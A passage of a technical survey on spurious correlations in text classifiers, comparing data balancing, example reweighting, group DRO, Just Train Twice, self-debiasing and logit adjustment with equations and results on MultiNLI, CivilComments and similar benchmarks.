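The first premise is the most doubtful, because most developers of text classifiers want to sort texts, not to test whether a machine understands language. Gardner and colleagues themselves write that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful for sorting film reviews and misleading only in such a test.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses sentences such as "The pizza was delicious" to distinguish two kinds of correlation between words and sentiment. Suppose 70% of pizza reviews are positive, but only 30% of sushi reviews are. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment, so this correlation is spurious in the causal sense, and it could reverse in a town that prefers sushi. Changing "delicious" to "greasy" does change the sentiment, and "delicious" would stop being correlated with praise only if its meaning changed.

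A developer can stop "pizza" from predicting positive sentiment by collecting more complaints about pizza, but doing the same for "delicious" would require very strange data. In Eisenstein's model, a positive sentence either contains a positive adjective ("was delicious") or negates a negative one ("wasn't disappointing"), and negative sentences work the other way round. If one sentence in ten contains a negation, whatever its sentiment, 90% of the sentences with positive adjectives are positive. Half of all sentences would have to contain a negation for neither the adjectives nor the negations to predict the label. Even then, replacing "delicious" with a negative adjective would change a sentence's sentiment, so a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

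How well balancing works also depends on whether a feature is irrelevant to the label or necessary but not sufficient for it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared the two kinds in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, using examples from MultiNLI. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks that they added to some hypotheses. The other was word overlap, which is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. For each feature, they balanced the labels among examples with and without it, trained RoBERTa on one group, and tested it on both. Accuracy was similar in both groups for the exclamation marks, but a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the right answer was entailment.

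High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. Classifying a high-overlap example may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap example may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balanced labels don't supply that knowledge, so a developer also needs enough of the harder, low-overlap examples.

Schwartz and Stanovsky add that people rely on default assumptions whenever a text leaves something out. The answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, but a reader who sees no date assumes that the question is about the present. A model trained on data without the regularities that support such assumptions would have no defaults. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they want to discourage the default. The usefulness of defaults therefore doesn't justify leaving the link between "gay" and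 toxicity in a comment filter's training data, although that link is as hard to remove completely as any other.

Whether a dataset is fully debiased also depends on the definition of a spurious correlation. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. Many papers used more than one criterion. In 44% of them, spurious correlations were those that don't hold on new data, in 36% irrelevant ones, in 28% harmful ones, and in 18% ones that a person wouldn't use. A correlation between a dialect and the label "offensive" may hold on new data from the same annotators and still be harmful.

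### Unknown biases and missing group labels

Even with a clear definition of bias, a developer has to find the correlations before removing them. Some are easy to recognize once a program has listed them. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) tested how well keywords alone predict the labels in collections of true and false claims, and flagged twelve datasets. In one set of tweets, nearly all those that mentioned politicians were labeled "false", and only the tweets about Trump had more varied labels.

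A simple check of this kind can miss a lot. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) warns that a simple model detects only the dominant shortcuts, while BERT can learn thousands, so a poor score for the simple model doesn't show that the data are clean. (Automated methods of discovering shortcuts look for the rest, with mixed success.)

Some evidence suggests that trained models retain many small correlations. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a classifier's internal vectors linked each of many keywords to each label. They trained models on mixtures of datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time, and compared the results. The change in the keyword links always matched the omitted dataset better than any other. However, some links are legitimate, and datasets can define a label such as "anger" differently, so this doesn't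 show how many of the links are shortcuts.

Balancing also requires group labels, which can be hard to get. If the text names the group, such as a religion, a program can find most cases. If the group is a characteristic of the author, the developer has to ask the author or guess. European data protection law allows organizations to process information about people's ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation only under narrow conditions, and a guess based on writing style will often be wrong.

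Balancing groups one at a time can leave a skew where they overlap, just as balancing single words can leave a skew in pairs of words. Suppose 500 comments mention Black people, 500 mention women, and half of each set is toxic. If 100 comments mention both, 80 of them could still be toxic, provided that 170 of the other 400 in each set are toxic.

Also balancing the combinations of identities that occur together soon leaves too few examples. The eight identities in CivilComments can occur in 255 combinations, with an average of only about 70 toxic training comments each, and many combinations must have far fewer or none. Subsampling would then leave almost no data, and oversampling would repeat a few comments hundreds of times. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) also points out that a model that stops relying on the correlations with group labels may start relying on others.

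### New correlations from merged datasets

Adding data from another source to help with rare groups can create a new shortcut. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less* by training chest X-ray classifiers on data from one hospital or two, for nine diagnostic labels and every pairing of four datasets. They tested each classifier on both hospitals, grouped the patients by hospital and by whether they had the condition, and recorded accuracy in the worst of the four groups.

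Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though it made the training data more similar to the test data. The likely cause is that the rates of conditions differed between datasets (pneumonia's was 6.8% in one and 1.3% in another). A model that recognizes the hospital can use it to guess the diagnosis, and a network could identify which of the four datasets an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for the others.

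The researchers then removed examples until the condition was equally common at both hospitals. This balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it discarded data.

Text has the same problem. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, used clinical notes from two sources, in which 41.1% and 19.8% of the notes recorded drug abuse. The difference probably reflects how people had selected the notes, not how common drug abuse was. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe how such a difference affects a prediction. If $s$ stands for features of a note that reveal only its source $z$, such as a local abbreviation,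 then

$$P(Y \mid s) = \sum_z P(Y \mid z)\,P(z \mid s).$$

If an abbreviation unrelated to drugs makes it 90% likely that a note came from the first source, the note's probability of drug abuse is 39% (0.9 × 41.1% + 0.1 × 19.8%). If another such abbreviation makes the second source 90% likely, the probability is 22%.

Tan and colleagues built software that tests text classifiers as the link between a text's source and its label changes, using data that include hate speech from two collections. They found that removing this link from the training data still worked well compared with more complex methods. Removing it requires a record of where each text came from, so developers should keep that record when they merge datasets.

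Sometimes a dataset cannot be balanced because each label comes from only one source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) examines a classifier with 16 gene labels, each found in only one of eight studies. Knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label, and there were no examples of the same label from a second study that a developer could have repeated or given more weight. A hate speech dataset would have the same flaw if all its hateful posts came from one forum and all its harmless ones from another.

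### Amplifying bias on purpose

If some shortcuts always remain, models need to cope with them. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that balanced datasets make this ability harder to test, because nobody knows which subtle correlations are left. As a stress test, they propose making the training set more biased and testing models on exceptions to its patterns. They don't recommend collecting biased data for ordinary use.

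One of their three ways of finding exceptions starts with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. They group examples that have similar internal vectors and find the most common label in each group. Examples with another label count as exceptions. Removing these left 79% of the training data in MultiNLI and 82% in QQP. A larger RoBERTa model trained on the rest did much worse on the exceptions in the test data:

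| Training data | Exceptions in MultiNLI | Exceptions in QQP |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Random sample, same size as the biased set | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Biased examples only | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Biased examples, with less weight on the most biased | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Most ambiguous third of the biased examples | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The random sample shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the drop. On the ordinary test sets, models trained on biased examples lost only 2 to 4 points, so a developer who looked only at those results would hardly have noticed a problem. Neither debiasing method helped much, which suggests that such methods need at least some examples that go against the bias.

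The test is deliberately extreme, since every example contradicts the patterns in the training data. QQP has two labels, so 31.3% is well below chance, but a result that low is expected on such a test. Some of the examples are probably also mislabelled, and no model should be expected to get those right.

When Reif and Schwartz put 20% of the exceptions back into the training data, the models recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Adding more helped less, and even with 70% of the exceptions restored, the models had not recovered all of it. This supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's concession that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve results on new data even if it can't remove them all. Filtering can reduce slight skews too. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words had a significant skew in SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a model than in a random sample of the same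 size. With a limited budget, a developer will probably gain more from collecting some exceptions to each of several strong shortcuts than from trying to balance one of them perfectly.

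## Changing the weight of examples during training

Most datasets contain at least some exceptions to their shortcuts, such as harmless comments that mention gay people. A developer who can't collect more of them can give the existing ones more influence by weighting the examples in the loss:

$$\hat R_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is ERM when every weight $w_i$ equals 1. Weighting methods differ mainly in where the weights come from and whether they change during training.

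### Fixed weights and why they fade

A common method weights each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, $n/n_g$. In the CivilComments training data, a toxic comment that mentions no identity would get a weight of 21.1 and a non-toxic one 1.8. Each group then has the same total influence, as with oversampling.

A model too small to fit every training example must get some wrong, and the weights affect which ones. A large network can fit them all, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of images a network labelled as dogs. Networks trained with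 different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%). The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

Weighting can lose its effect during training because an example's influence on the model, though multiplied by its weight, still shrinks as the wrong label becomes less probable. With two labels, that probability is roughly $e^{-m}$ when the correct label's logit is higher by a large margin $m$. An example with a weight of 16 therefore has no more influence than an ordinary one once its margin is $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ larger. If the model can fit all the data, training without regularization keeps increasing every margin. A difference of 2.8 matters when the margins are around 5, but hardly when they are around 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for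 deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports experiments consistent with the original results.

Fine-tuning usually ends long before example weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights needed over 100 epochs to settle, while fine-tuning typically lasts three or four. Fixed weights can therefore work in practice, but how well depends on when training ends. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect, because it limits how far the margins can grow. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve it. Removing examples from one class changed predictions even in fully trained networks.

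Inverse-frequency weighting also assumes that the smallest group needs the most weight. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) drew training pairs from the six MultiNLI groups with equal probability. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training (ERM). They suspect that training favored the rarest group at the expense of the others. The difference is within the margin of error, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found a small gain with a very similar procedure, so equal group weights probably have little effect on this dataset.

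### Group distributionally robust optimization

Sagawa and colleagues' alternative, group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A simple algorithm would train only on the worst group at each step, but the worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes training unstable. Group DRO therefore gives every group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually. With batches of examples, it repeats these steps:

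1. Calculate each group's average loss $L_g$ on the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}.$$

3. Change the model's parameters so as to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table shows two updates for a toxicity filter. The losses are invented, and a step size of 1 makes the changes easy to see. All the weights start at 25%.

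| Group | Share of CivilComments | Loss, step 1 | Weight after step 1 | Loss, step 2 | Weight after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 0.1 | 14% | 0.2 | 9% |
| Non-toxic, identity mentioned | 33.6% | 0.4 | 18% | 0.9 | 25% |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 6.6% | 0.8 | 27% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 1.2 | 41% | 0.5 | 38% |

In the first step, toxic comments that don't mention an identity have the highest loss. Their weight becomes 0.25 × $e^{1.2}$ = 0.83, which is 41% of the total of 2.04. The model now learns mostly from toxic comments and starts to flag more harmless comments that mention an identity. The loss on these harmless comments rises to 0.9, and the second update raises their weight from 18% to 25%. Two other groups now have higher losses than toxic comments that don't mention an identity, but those toxic comments still have the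 largest weight because the weights build up over all the steps.

Fixed weights can't always replace group DRO. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. This equivalence can fail when the loss isn't convex, as with neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

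Group DRO also fails if the model fits the training data too well. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it classified at least 99% of the training pairs correctly in every MultiNLI group, every group's loss was close to zero, so reweighting the groups had little effect. Worst-group test accuracy was 66.4%, hardly better than ERM's 65.7%. Early stopping raised it to 77.7% for group DRO but only to 66.0% for ERM. Average accuracy was then 81.4% for group DRO and 82.8% for ERM. A much stronger penalty on large parameters also worked for image models, but it didn't help BERT.

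Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. An adjusted version of group DRO allows for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which is $0.1C$ for a group of 100 examples and $0.01C$ for a group of 10,000. On a set of bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C$ too high helped the small groups but hurt the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues did not try the adjustment on MultiNLI.

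The cost in average accuracy varies by dataset. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list these results for BERT:

| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
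| Group DRO with a penalty on group differences | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

On MultiNLI, group DRO improved performance on the worst group without reducing average performance. On CivilComments, errors per 1,000 comments rose from 146 to 182. The last row shows Park and colleagues' method, which adds a term to the loss that discourages the classifier from using differences between groups that have the same label.

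The method needs a group label for every training example. In its basic form it also can't handle overlapping groups, so researchers usually replace the 16 groups in CivilComments with the four in the worked example. Comments about Muslims and comments about Christians then share a group, whose average loss can be low even if the model does poorly on one of them. The groups don't have to be demographic. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups examples by difficulty.

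### Just Train Twice

Labelling every comment by the identities it mentions is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) designed *Just Train Twice* (JTT) to train without such labels. JTT first trains a model briefly. This model correctly classifies the examples that follow a shortcut but gets many of the exceptions wrong, so the examples it misclassifies can stand in for a small group. JTT repeats these examples, called the error set, when it trains a second model. Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two other methods that need no group labels in training. CVaR DRO trains at each step only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model finds relatively hard.

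| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 92.5% | 60.5% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 92.5% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| JTT | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On CivilComments, JTT nearly matched group DRO's accuracy in the worst group and had higher average accuracy. On MultiNLI, it achieved about half of group DRO's improvement in the worst group, and its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found no improvement from JTT on MultiNLI.

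The make-up of the error sets helps to explain the difference. On MultiNLI, the error set contained 67.1% of the worst group's examples, but these made up only 2.2% of the set. Given these figures, the set must have included roughly 30% of the training data, so JTT was repeating many examples that had nothing to do with the shortcut. On CivilComments, the error set contained 96.9% of the worst group but only around 11% of the training data.

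That 11% is also the share of toxic comments in the training data, possibly because the first model classified almost every comment as non-toxic. If so, JTT did little more than balance the labels. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this, but Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset, and in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, label balancing scored within half a point of JTT.

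JTT also stops working if the first model trains for too long. The BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to 99.9% accuracy on MultiNLI would have left only about 200 of the 206,175 training pairs to repeat. A developer therefore has to tune both the length of the first run and the number of repetitions, and has to train two models for each new length tried.

As with the balancing methods, the tuning needs group labels. On photographs of celebrities, choosing the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 40.6%. But the validation set can be small, since on the bird photographs JTT did just as well with 119 labelled validation images as with the full set of about 1,200.

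Frequently updating JTT's error set can lower accuracy, even though the model's errors change as it learns. When Liu and colleagues updated the set every 10 or 20 epochs on the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% with a fixed set to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. CVaR DRO, which chooses its examples again at every step, had the same weakness. At some points in training it gave extra weight to only 20% of the worst group's examples, while JTT covered nearly 90% throughout. Group DRO also changes its weights at every step, but it averages the loss over a whole group and adjusts the weights gradually, which probably keeps them steadier.

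### Mistaking wrong labels for rare groups

An example can have a high loss because it is an exception to a shortcut or because its label is wrong. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 texts contains 100 exceptions and 300 labelling errors, and the first model misclassifies exactly these 400. If JTT then includes each of them 10 times, the share of wrong labels in the training data rises from 3% to 22%.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) describes how methods for noisy labels conflict with methods for small groups, because the former treat examples with a low loss as more reliable, while the latter favour those with a high loss. Knowing which group each example belongs to doesn't solve this if one group has more label errors than the others. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) includes an experiment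 with two groups of 450 artificial examples and one of 100, in which 20% of the labels in one large group were wrong. That group's loss stayed the highest, so group DRO put all the weight on it and neglected the small group, whose labels were correct. Something similar could happen in CivilComments if annotators disagree more about comments on some identities than on others.

One remedy, used in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), is to give extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out. A simple rule can describe "harmless comments that mention Muslims" but not randomly scattered labelling errors. On two image datasets with added label noise, this method clearly outperformed JTT. For text, *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) flipped labels at random in MultiNLI and reports that its own method, which also finds groups automatically,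 held up better than ERM and group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) attempts to deal with both problems together.

Wrong labels may be less of a danger for methods that keep updating the examples' weights during training. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), training that emphasized high-loss images outperformed training that emphasized random ones when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The paper's explanation is that a mislabelled image's loss fluctuates, so it rarely stays among the highest-loss images for many epochs, unlike an image from a small group.

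All these experiments used random label errors. Annotators who systematically mislabel one dialect as offensive create a pattern that the model can learn, so the wrong labels would have a low loss. Methods that give extra weight to high-loss examples would then emphasize the correctly labelled exceptions, which helps, but they would leave the wrong labels in place.

### Self-debiasing with a shallow model

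A developer can also lower the weight of easy examples instead of raising the weight of hard ones. Utama and colleagues had seen that BERT picks up a planted cue very early in fine-tuning. They concluded that a model trained on very little data, which they call a shallow model, would rely mainly on shortcuts, so it could be used to identify the examples a shortcut can solve. For MNLI, they trained BERT for three epochs on 2,000 of the 392,000 sentence pairs. For QQP, they trained it for four epochs on 500 pairs.

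The shallow model then estimates the probability $p_i$ of the correct label for each of the other training examples, and the main model trains with the weights

$$w_i = 1 - p_i.$$

A pair has a weight of 0.05 if the shallow model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and a weight of 0.9 if it gives the correct label only 10%. This works only if the shallow model is confident. After one epoch on 5,000 pairs, it gave most of its answers a probability of around 40%, which would have made the weights nearly equal. Utama and colleagues therefore looked for settings at which the model was right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and more than 90% confident in most of its answers. Checking these two figures requires neither group labels nor a test set built around a known shortcut. It also takes far less computation than JTT's first run.

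Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% that reweighting achieved when researchers specified word overlap as the shortcut in advance. Accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 84.5% to 81.4%, because the easy examples also contain useful information.

On paraphrases, the method moved many errors from one kind of pair to another. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, other pairs | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, other pairs |
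|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing | 75.7 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |

The model became much better at identifying pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings, and worse at identifying real paraphrases.

To limit such losses, Utama and colleagues reduce the correction as training goes on, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace the shallow model's probabilities for the $K$ labels with

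$$\tilde p_j = \frac{p_j^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a).$$

The exponent falls from 1 to a minimum $a$, set to 0.8, during training. If the shallow model assigns 90% probability to the correct label and 5% to each of the other two, the example's weight rises from 0.10 at the start to about 0.17 at the end. With annealing, accuracy on HANS was 69.7%, and the model recovered some of the accuracy it had lost on MNLI. On PAWS, the F1 score was 46.4 for paraphrases and 61.8 for the other pairs. With $a = 0$, all examples have the same weight by the end, and the improvement on PAWS disappeared, so a model can evidently relearn a shortcut late in training.

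The shallow model is fairly reliable but can fail. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples of MNLI, and one did no better than guessing. A developer would notice this immediately and could train another on a new sample.

Lowering examples' weights also may not remove the cue behind a shortcut from the model. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, trained a simple classifier to detect negation cues in BERT's internal vectors. The classifier was right 85.4% of the time when BERT had ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and 87.1% when it was trained with reweighting. They conclude that reweighting changes how the model connects the cue to the labels but leaves the cue in its vectors. If so, further fine-tuning on skewed data could easily restore the shortcut.

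### RobustDebias

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, February 2026) applied the robust objective to stereotypes in BERT and three related models. Its method, RobustDebias, continues training the models to guess hidden words, using template sentences about demographic groups. A small additional network sorts the sentences into six groups by the model's internal vectors, giving more weight to demographic categories with few sentences. The loss then uses only the sentences that the model predicts worst in each group.

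The table shows how often the models preferred a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one on the StereoSet test, where 50% is ideal. Sentences about gender, race and religion, which the test covers, made up either all or a minority of the training sentences.

| Training objective | BERT, all | RoBERTa, all | BERT, minority | RoBERTa, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.2% | 65.1% | 63.9% | 66.1% |
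| Group DRO | 59.8% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Automatic groups, no demographic information | 53.3% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| RobustDebias | 52.3% | 54.9% | 56.5% | 54.9% |

Automatic groups alone produced most of the improvement over ERM. The demographic information added 0.3 to 1.9 points, and some of that may be chance, since Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per method. RobustDebias requires information about which demographic category each training sentence is about, but it doesn't require lists of biased words.

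These results are about word probabilities, which Felkner and colleagues found to be a poor guide to bias on other tasks. Fine-tuning one of these models on skewed comments could also bring the bias back.

### Dynamic balanced sampling

Changing which examples the model sees in each epoch has much the same effect as changing their weights. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) combines this with generated data to correct an ELECTRA-Small model that had already learned the shortcuts in SNLI.

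To find the shortcuts, Román Jaimes scored each two-word phrase $w$ by how strongly it indicates a label $l$:

$$\text{score}(w,l) = \log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list. The top phrase for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurred 1,784 times, always with that label. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of 14,631 pairs containing such phrases to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. Two language models had to approve each edit. After editing, "nobody is" appeared equally often with two labels.

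Each epoch of further training used these pairs, their originals, and an equal number of pairs (29,262) drawn at random from the rest of SNLI, with a new draw each epoch. For comparison, Román Jaimes also trained a model on only the edited pairs and their originals. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model labels both an edited pair and its original correctly.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
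|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs and originals only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| With a new random sample each epoch | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary pairs preserved most of the accuracy on SNLI without reducing the gain in consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the drop to 84.1% to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new data. Label imbalance may also have contributed. The edits turned neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions but never the reverse, so only about a sixth of the pairs in that training set were neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. Adding the random samples raised the share to about a quarter.

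The experiment included no model trained with one fixed random sample, so it doesn't show that the sample has to change every epoch. The consistency test came from the same generator as the training data and targeted the same phrases, so it is not evidence that the model would do better on other shortcuts, such as the word overlap in HANS. The proportions here stay fixed during training, unlike the weights in group DRO, which change with the model's performance. Fixed proportions avoid unstable weights, but a developer has to choose the right mixture in advance.

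## Adjusting the model's outputs during and after training

Weights change how strongly each example influences a model. A developer who knows the size of a skew can instead correct the logits, either in the loss during training, so that learning the skew no longer reduces the loss, or in the outputs of a finished model. Both methods will make the classifier misclassify some texts it used to get right, so it matters whose texts they are.

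### Correcting for label imbalance

Bayes' rule shows how the frequency of a label enters a classifier's output:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

A classifier trained with cross-entropy loss estimates the left-hand side, which includes the label's overall share $P(y)$. Dividing by $P(y)$ leaves $P(x \mid y)$, which measures how typical the text is of that label, times a factor that is the same for every label. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so dividing a probability means subtracting from a logit. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore choose the label with the highest value of

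$$z_y - \tau \ln \pi_y,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the label's share of the training data and $\tau$ is a strength, normally 1.

If 95% of the comments are non-toxic and 5% are toxic, the correction raises the toxic logit by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ relative to the non-toxic logit. The filter then labels a comment toxic when its original probability of being toxic is above 5%, instead of 50%. This minimizes the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two labels.

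The same correction can go into the loss:

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y + \ln \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \ln \pi_k}}.$$

The developer can add the logarithm of each label's share of the training data, $\ln \pi_y$, to that label's logit $z_y$ during training and leave it out afterwards. Training fits the sum $z_y + \ln \pi_y$ to the skewed data, so the logit only has to capture what distinguishes the labels. If 5% of the comments are toxic, the sums give every comment a 5% probability of being toxic at the start, when the logits are equal. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit then has a magnitude of 0.95 for a toxic comment and 0.05 for a non-toxic one. Since there are 19 times as many non-toxic comments, the two labels have the same total effect on the logits.

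A developer should use only one of the two forms. With both, the filter would classify a comment as toxic at an original probability of about 0.3%.

Both forms need reasonably accurate probabilities. An offset of 2.94 changes few answers when an overconfident model's logits are 50 apart, and overconfidence is also why fixed weights gradually lose their effect in long training. Menon and colleagues suggest tuning $\tau$ or calibrating the model first, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) treats calibration as necessary. Some earlier methods instead divide the logits by the label shares, but this can make a rare label even less likely when its logit is negative. For example, a toxic logit of −1 divided by 0.05 becomes −20.

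The published tests on real data used images. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, applying the correction after training reduced the balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and including it in the loss reduced the error to 33.6%.

A simulation in the same paper makes it possible to work out where the errors go. The examples are points in a plane, normally distributed around (1, 1) for the rare label and (−1, −1) for the common one, and 5% have the rare label. With a variance of 1 in each direction, the best possible classifiers would make the following errors on 10,000 examples:

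| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare label missed (of 500) | 177 | 39 |
| Common label misclassified (of 9,500) | 67 | 747 |
| All errors | 244 | 786 |
| Balanced error | 18.1% | 7.9% |

If the points were comments, the corrected filter would catch 138 more toxic ones and wrongly flag 680 more harmless ones. About 62% of the comments it flagged would be harmless, up from 17% before the correction. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to flagged comments.

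### When the label shares change

The correction need not aim for equal shares. To prepare a classifier for any expected shares $\pi'_y$, a developer can use

$$z_y - \ln \pi_y + \ln \pi'_y.$$

If the expected shares are the same as in training, the two terms cancel and nothing changes.

A wrong guess about $\pi'_y$ can raise the error rate substantially. In the simulation, a classifier corrected for equal shares has an error rate of 7.9% whatever the real shares are. If the rare label still makes up 5% of the examples, the uncorrected classifier has an error rate of only 2.4%, and nearly all the extra errors from the correction fall on the common label. If the rare label's share rises to half, the uncorrected classifier's error rate rises to 18.1%, because it misses 35% of the examples with that label.

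The formula can also correct for the changed share of toxic comments in balanced training data. For a filter trained on the balanced version of CivilComments, subtracting 2.06 from every toxic logit restores the true toxic share of 11%. Because the offset is the same for all comments, it doesn't restore the link between identity terms and toxicity that the balancing removed.

These adjustments assume that only the label shares change between training and use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment requires the texts with each label to be similar in both. If people on a new website use different insults, no offset will make the filter recognize them. The model may also have learned label shares that differ from those in the dataset. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned shares from the model's predictions, which improved the accuracy of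 existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

An offset for label imbalance can also make a shortcut more harmful. Suppose a filter gives a harmless sentence a toxic logit 4 below its non-toxic logit, and adding the word "gay" raises the toxic logit by 2. The predicted probability of toxicity is 2% without the word and 12% with it, so the filter flags neither version. The offset for a 5% toxic share raises these probabilities to 26% and 72%, and the filter then flags only the version with "gay".

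### Product of experts

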